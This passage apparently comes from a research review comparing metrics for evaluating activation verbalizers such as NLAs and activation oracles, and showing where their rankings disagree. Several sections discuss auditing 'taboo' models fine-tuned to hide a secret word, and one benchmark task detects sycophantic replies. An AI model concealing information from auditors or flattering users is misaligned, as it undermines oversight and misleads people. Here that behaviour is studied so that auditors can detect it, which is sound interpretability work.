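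The recipes also have different strengths. Adding activations from other layers helped the NLA report concepts that the researchers had injected at layer 12. Adding a summary of earlier tokens then improved the book-period score but made little difference elsewhere, so the value of the summary depends almost entirely on whether the evaluation includes books.

Even two metrics that both search explanations for words can give different results. Blasi Núñez and colleagues further trained the released NLAs on differences between the activations of a taboo model and those of the original model. They added a bonus α to the reward when an explanation contained the secret word. They then counted the explanations that contained the secret word and, separately, those that contained words about hiding something, such as "hint" and "secret".

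With α = 1, the secret word's hit rate on held-out taboo models rose by an average of 26.4 percentage points for Qwen, while the hit rate for the general vocabulary fell by 9.0. With α = 0.5, the general vocabulary appeared in nearly all explanations at almost every token position, but the secret word's hit rate showed little lasting improvement. The NLA had learned to describe a secret-word game whatever the input was. A researcher who counted only the general vocabulary would have ranked the α = 0.5 version higher, although it didn't help an auditor find the secret word.

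### Eleven tasks in one number

A benchmark can reduce the dependence on a single test by averaging several. AObench, the set of tests for activation oracles by Bauer and colleagues, has eleven tasks:

| Task | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Describe the model's reasoning without inventing details |
| Domain confusion | Identify the subject of the problem |
| Missing information | Notice that the model lacks a key fact |
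| Number prediction | Give the numbers in a calculation |
| Vagueness | Give a concrete description that could be wrong |
| Activation sensitivity | Give different answers when the same tokens follow different text |
| Sycophancy | Detect a reply that tells users what they want to hear |
| Taboo | Name the secret word |
| PersonaQA | Answer questions about the system prompt |
| MMLU prediction | Predict the answer the model would give if interrupted |
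| Backtracking | Recognize that the model is about to revise its reasoning |

The first four tasks also make up the separate hallucination score.

These tasks have different guessing rates, so Bauer and colleagues adjust the scores for chance before averaging them. They don't state the formula, but the usual one is

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

After this rescaling, chance performance scores 0 and 75 per cent accuracy on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The full set of training changes raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.435. Most tasks improved, no single task accounted for the gain, and the ranking of the recipes stayed the same across random seeds. The average is therefore good evidence that the new oracle is better overall.

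The average still depends on how the researchers score each task. On the sycophancy task, the formula turns the original oracle's accuracy of 0.50 into 0 and its AUC of 0.83 into 0.66. If all eleven tasks count equally, switching from accuracy to AUC on this task alone would raise the average by 0.66/11, or 0.06. That is close to the 0.066 gained from the new question-and-answer data, the largest single improvement in the training recipe.

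An average can also hide the improvement that users notice most. Bauer and colleagues consider the gain in specificity substantial, but with equal weights it accounts for only 0.012 of the 0.191 rise in the average. Similarly, inserting the activations more strongly had little effect on the average but raised the hallucination score from 79 to 85 per cent.

The benchmark and the training loss can also lead to different conclusions. In a workshop abstract, Bauer and colleagues report a negative result for oracles that read several layers, because the extra layers reduced the training loss without a substantial gain on later tests. Their full paper reports that reading five neighbouring layers raised the AObench average by 0.05. Whether 0.05 is substantial is partly a matter of judgment, but the training loss alone would not have shown whether the change was useful.

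Averages over different target models have the same weakness. Blasi Núñez and colleagues had an AI agent use several tools to find out what three fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B had learned, and a judge graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. The conclusions averaged 3.18 with the activation oracle and 2.67 with the NLA. The oracle led by 4.73 to 2.93 on the copy that gave risky financial advice, but the NLA led by 2.80 to 2.00 on the copy that gave bad medical advice. With only three copies, replacing one could change which of the two has the higher average.

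### How many activations the verbalizer receives

A ranking can change even if the metric stays the same. In Bauer and colleagues' test of why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation, which was below the text-only baseline. It matched the baseline with about 20 activations and beat it with 50, scoring 2.10. The oracle, questions and grading were the same each time, so a paper could report any of the three rankings by choosing the number of activations.

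Bauer and colleagues think that the relevant information is spread over tens of tokens, so they use at least 20 activations by default. They also found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied. This makes it hard to compare different kinds of verbalizer. If a standard NLA, which reads one activation, is compared with an oracle that reads 50, the result reflects the amount of input as well as the method.

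More input doesn't always help. In Karvonen and colleagues' taboo test, the oracle trained only on LatentQA data did far better with one well-chosen activation than with those of the whole prompt. Bazzani and Mossing's experiments with averaged activations suggest why. Suppose a signal of size s appears at only one of w tokens, and each token also has unrelated content of typical size σ. Averaging over the w tokens reduces the signal to s/w and the unrelated content to about σ/√w, so the ratio between them is

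(s/w) / (σ/√w) = s / (σ√w)

If the signal appears at every token, averaging leaves it at s, and the ratio is s√w/σ. Averaging over 16 tokens therefore makes the ratio four times lower in the first case and four times higher in the second. This fits their results, in which wider averages lowered the taboo score but raised the fabrication score up to the length of the invented passage. A benchmark with a fixed width would favour one of these tests over the other.

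### Reconstruction and hit rates across four models

We can compare FVE with word searches using Blasi Núñez and colleagues' results. For the four released NLAs, FVE rises with the size of the target model, from Qwen2.5-7B through the two Gemma models to Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows how often explanations of the "king − man + woman" analogies contained the target word, for activations taken from the word itself and from the three template tokens after it. The last column gives τ between each row's ranking of the NLAs and their ranking by FVE.

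| Token | Qwen 7B | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 79.8% | 86.5% | 83.5% | 80.7% | 0 |
| Start of the assistant's turn | 53.7% | 73.5% | 84.3% | 92.9% | 1 |
| Role name | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% | −0.67 |
| Final line break | 5.2% | 14.8% | 22.5% | 87.2% | 1 |

The role-name row is uninformative because almost no explanation of that token's activation contained the target. In the other rows, the hit rates match the FVE order perfectly or not at all, depending on the token. Llama has a large advantage only at the final line break, perhaps because it still represents the word several tokens later.

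On taboo models, the ranking by best hit rate doesn't match the ranking by FVE either. Qwen did better than Gemma 12B, which was the weakest overall, and Gemma 27B did better than Llama. If Gemma 12B also had the lowest best hit rate, we know the order of four of the six model pairs. Two agree with the FVE ranking and two reverse it, so τ is between −0.33 and 0.33, depending on the other two pairs.

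Part of the mismatch arises because the FVE ranking comes from the original models, while the taboo test uses differences between the original and fine-tuned models. On prompts that asked for the secret word, FVE was 0.31 lower for Llama's taboo copies than for the original Llama, but 0.10 higher for Qwen's copies than for the original, so Llama's lead in FVE largely disappears on these activations.

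Torrielli and colleagues also searched NLA explanations for secret words in taboo copies of the same four models. Gemma 12B came second in their results but last in those of Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who used activation differences and twenty secret words. Torrielli and colleagues used ordinary activations and three words. Both groups searched for the secret word, so the rankings probably differ because of the activations and the words rather than the metric.

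### Metrics that agree

Changing the metric often leaves the ranking unchanged. Torrielli and colleagues' judge and their word search rank the four models in the same order. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares six verbalizers, including two versions of its own method, on activations from Qwen3-4B. The verbalizers' overall order is the same (τ = 1) under ROUGE-L, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning.

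The type of question matters more in this comparison. On questions about facts, LatentQA scored 0.200 on ROUGE-L and the activation oracle scored 0.129. On classification questions, the oracle scored slightly higher, at 0.270 to LatentQA's 0.264. That small gap is probably noise, since scores for single answers vary so much that even 1,500 answers per method would give a standard error of about 0.005. A benchmark with more classification questions would therefore make the two methods look more alike.

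### Grading the four explanations

The table shows the grades of the four constructed explanations for a taboo model that hides "moon". Explanation (A) names the word, (B) describes it as Earth's natural satellite, (C) lists sun, star, moon, ship and snow, and (D) mentions only a word game with a hidden common noun.

| Metric | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "moon" as a whole word | hit | miss | hit | miss |
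| Token F1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Judge: gives only "moon" or a description that fits nothing else | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge: plausible for a model that hides "moon" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Assertion risk from the source text alone (lower is better) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claim accuracy if the judge knows the word | 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Reader's gain when the other word is "dance" (nats) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
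| Reader's gain when the other word is "ship" (nats) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| FVE in the simplified example | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gain in log-probability (nats) | 6.9 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 0 |

(A) ranks first or ties for first on every metric except assertion risk, where (D) alone ranks first. (B) and (C) vary more in rank. The word search ranks (C) above (B), and the strict judge reverses that order. Both metrics rank (A) above (D), and each of the other four pairs is tied on at least one of them, so their τ is (1 − 1)/6 = 0.

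Each grade follows its metric's rule exactly, so judging errors did not cause the rankings to disagree, and more test items would not make them agree.

### Measurement error and different properties

With real verbalizers, it's harder to tell whether two metrics disagree because they are noisy or because they measure different properties. A standard formula from statistics gives a partial answer:

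r_observed = r_true · √(ρ₁ · ρ₂)

Here r_true is the correlation between the two underlying properties. Each metric's reliability, ρ₁ or ρ₂, is the correlation between two independent measurements made with that metric. If two metrics measure the same property with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, they will correlate at only √0.4, or about 0.63. A much lower correlation would suggest that they measure different properties.

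The formula assumes that errors are random and average out over many items, but some errors are systematic and remain however many items are scored. For example, a judge that accepts vague answers too easily will still favour vague verbalizers, and accuracy will still underrate an oracle that always says "No".

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests methods for scoring explanations of features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds, in cases where the correct explanation is known. It uses 80 artificial features, each with a rule for when the feature is strongly active, moderately active or inactive. For each feature, one explanation states the rule correctly and another swaps the strong and moderate cases. The paper's own scoring method, DAME, scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. A method that sorted activations into a few levels of strength did so for 67,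 and methods that only distinguished active from inactive cases did so for at most 22.

Whether the low scores count as errors depends on what the methods should measure. Both explanations correctly identify when the feature is active, so a method that checks only this should score them equally. Such a method may still be a good way to measure whether an explanation identifies the right cases, even though it is a poor way to measure whether the explanation predicts how strongly the feature activates.

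Another way to test metrics is to damage explanations on purpose and check whether each metric rates the intact versions better. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) did this by adding increasing noise to explanations from methods that do not verbalize activations. Of five established metrics, two reliably rated the intact versions better, one failed in the most important case, and two tended to rate the damaged versions better. The paper acknowledges that the result depends partly on the kind of damage. Three of the six metrics tested (the five plus a new one) use quantities derived from the same curves that the researchers damaged.

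In the constructed explanations, this test could change (A) to "The secret word is ship". The word search, the strict judge and the reader would all give the changed version a lower grade. Assertion risk from the source text would stay at 100 per cent, because the prompt supports neither word. Assertion risk therefore can't distinguish a correct explanation from a damaged one here, although it is still useful for finding invented details about the text.

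Noise could explain the continuation ranking of Lek and colleagues' three NLAs, but not the whole conflict between the rankings on behaviour and assertion risk. A difference between judges isn't the cause either, because the same judge model produced both scores. The two metrics seem to measure different properties. For example, an explanation can contain an invented name and still make clear that the model refused a request.

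An example from Blasi Núñez and colleagues also shows how a word search and a judge can give different results without either being wrong. One NLA explanation for the model that gave risky financial advice began "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". A search for "financial" would count this as a hit. But such genre and format labels appeared in nearly all the explanations, and the finance part in only some, so the agent usually treated the format as the main finding and didn't reach the right conclusion.

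### The missing comparison

No study appears to have used a string match, an LLM judge and a reader model to grade the same outputs from several kinds of verbalizer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* comes close by combining overlap scores with two LLM judges, but it doesn't use a reader model or include NLAs. Lek and colleagues use a reader model and a claim check, but only on NLAs. AObench covers only activation oracles.

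Li, Guo and colleagues found that SelfIE's ranking reversed between the simulator and the judge. This is direct evidence that the order of methods can change on the same outputs, although the result concerns short descriptions of features.

Scores can depend on the grading set-up even when the metric stays the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated scores for feature explanations to choices in the pipeline. A comparison of metrics for verbalizers would therefore have to keep the prompts, activations and judge model fixed. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how often changing the metric alone would reverse the ranking of an activation oracle and an NLA.
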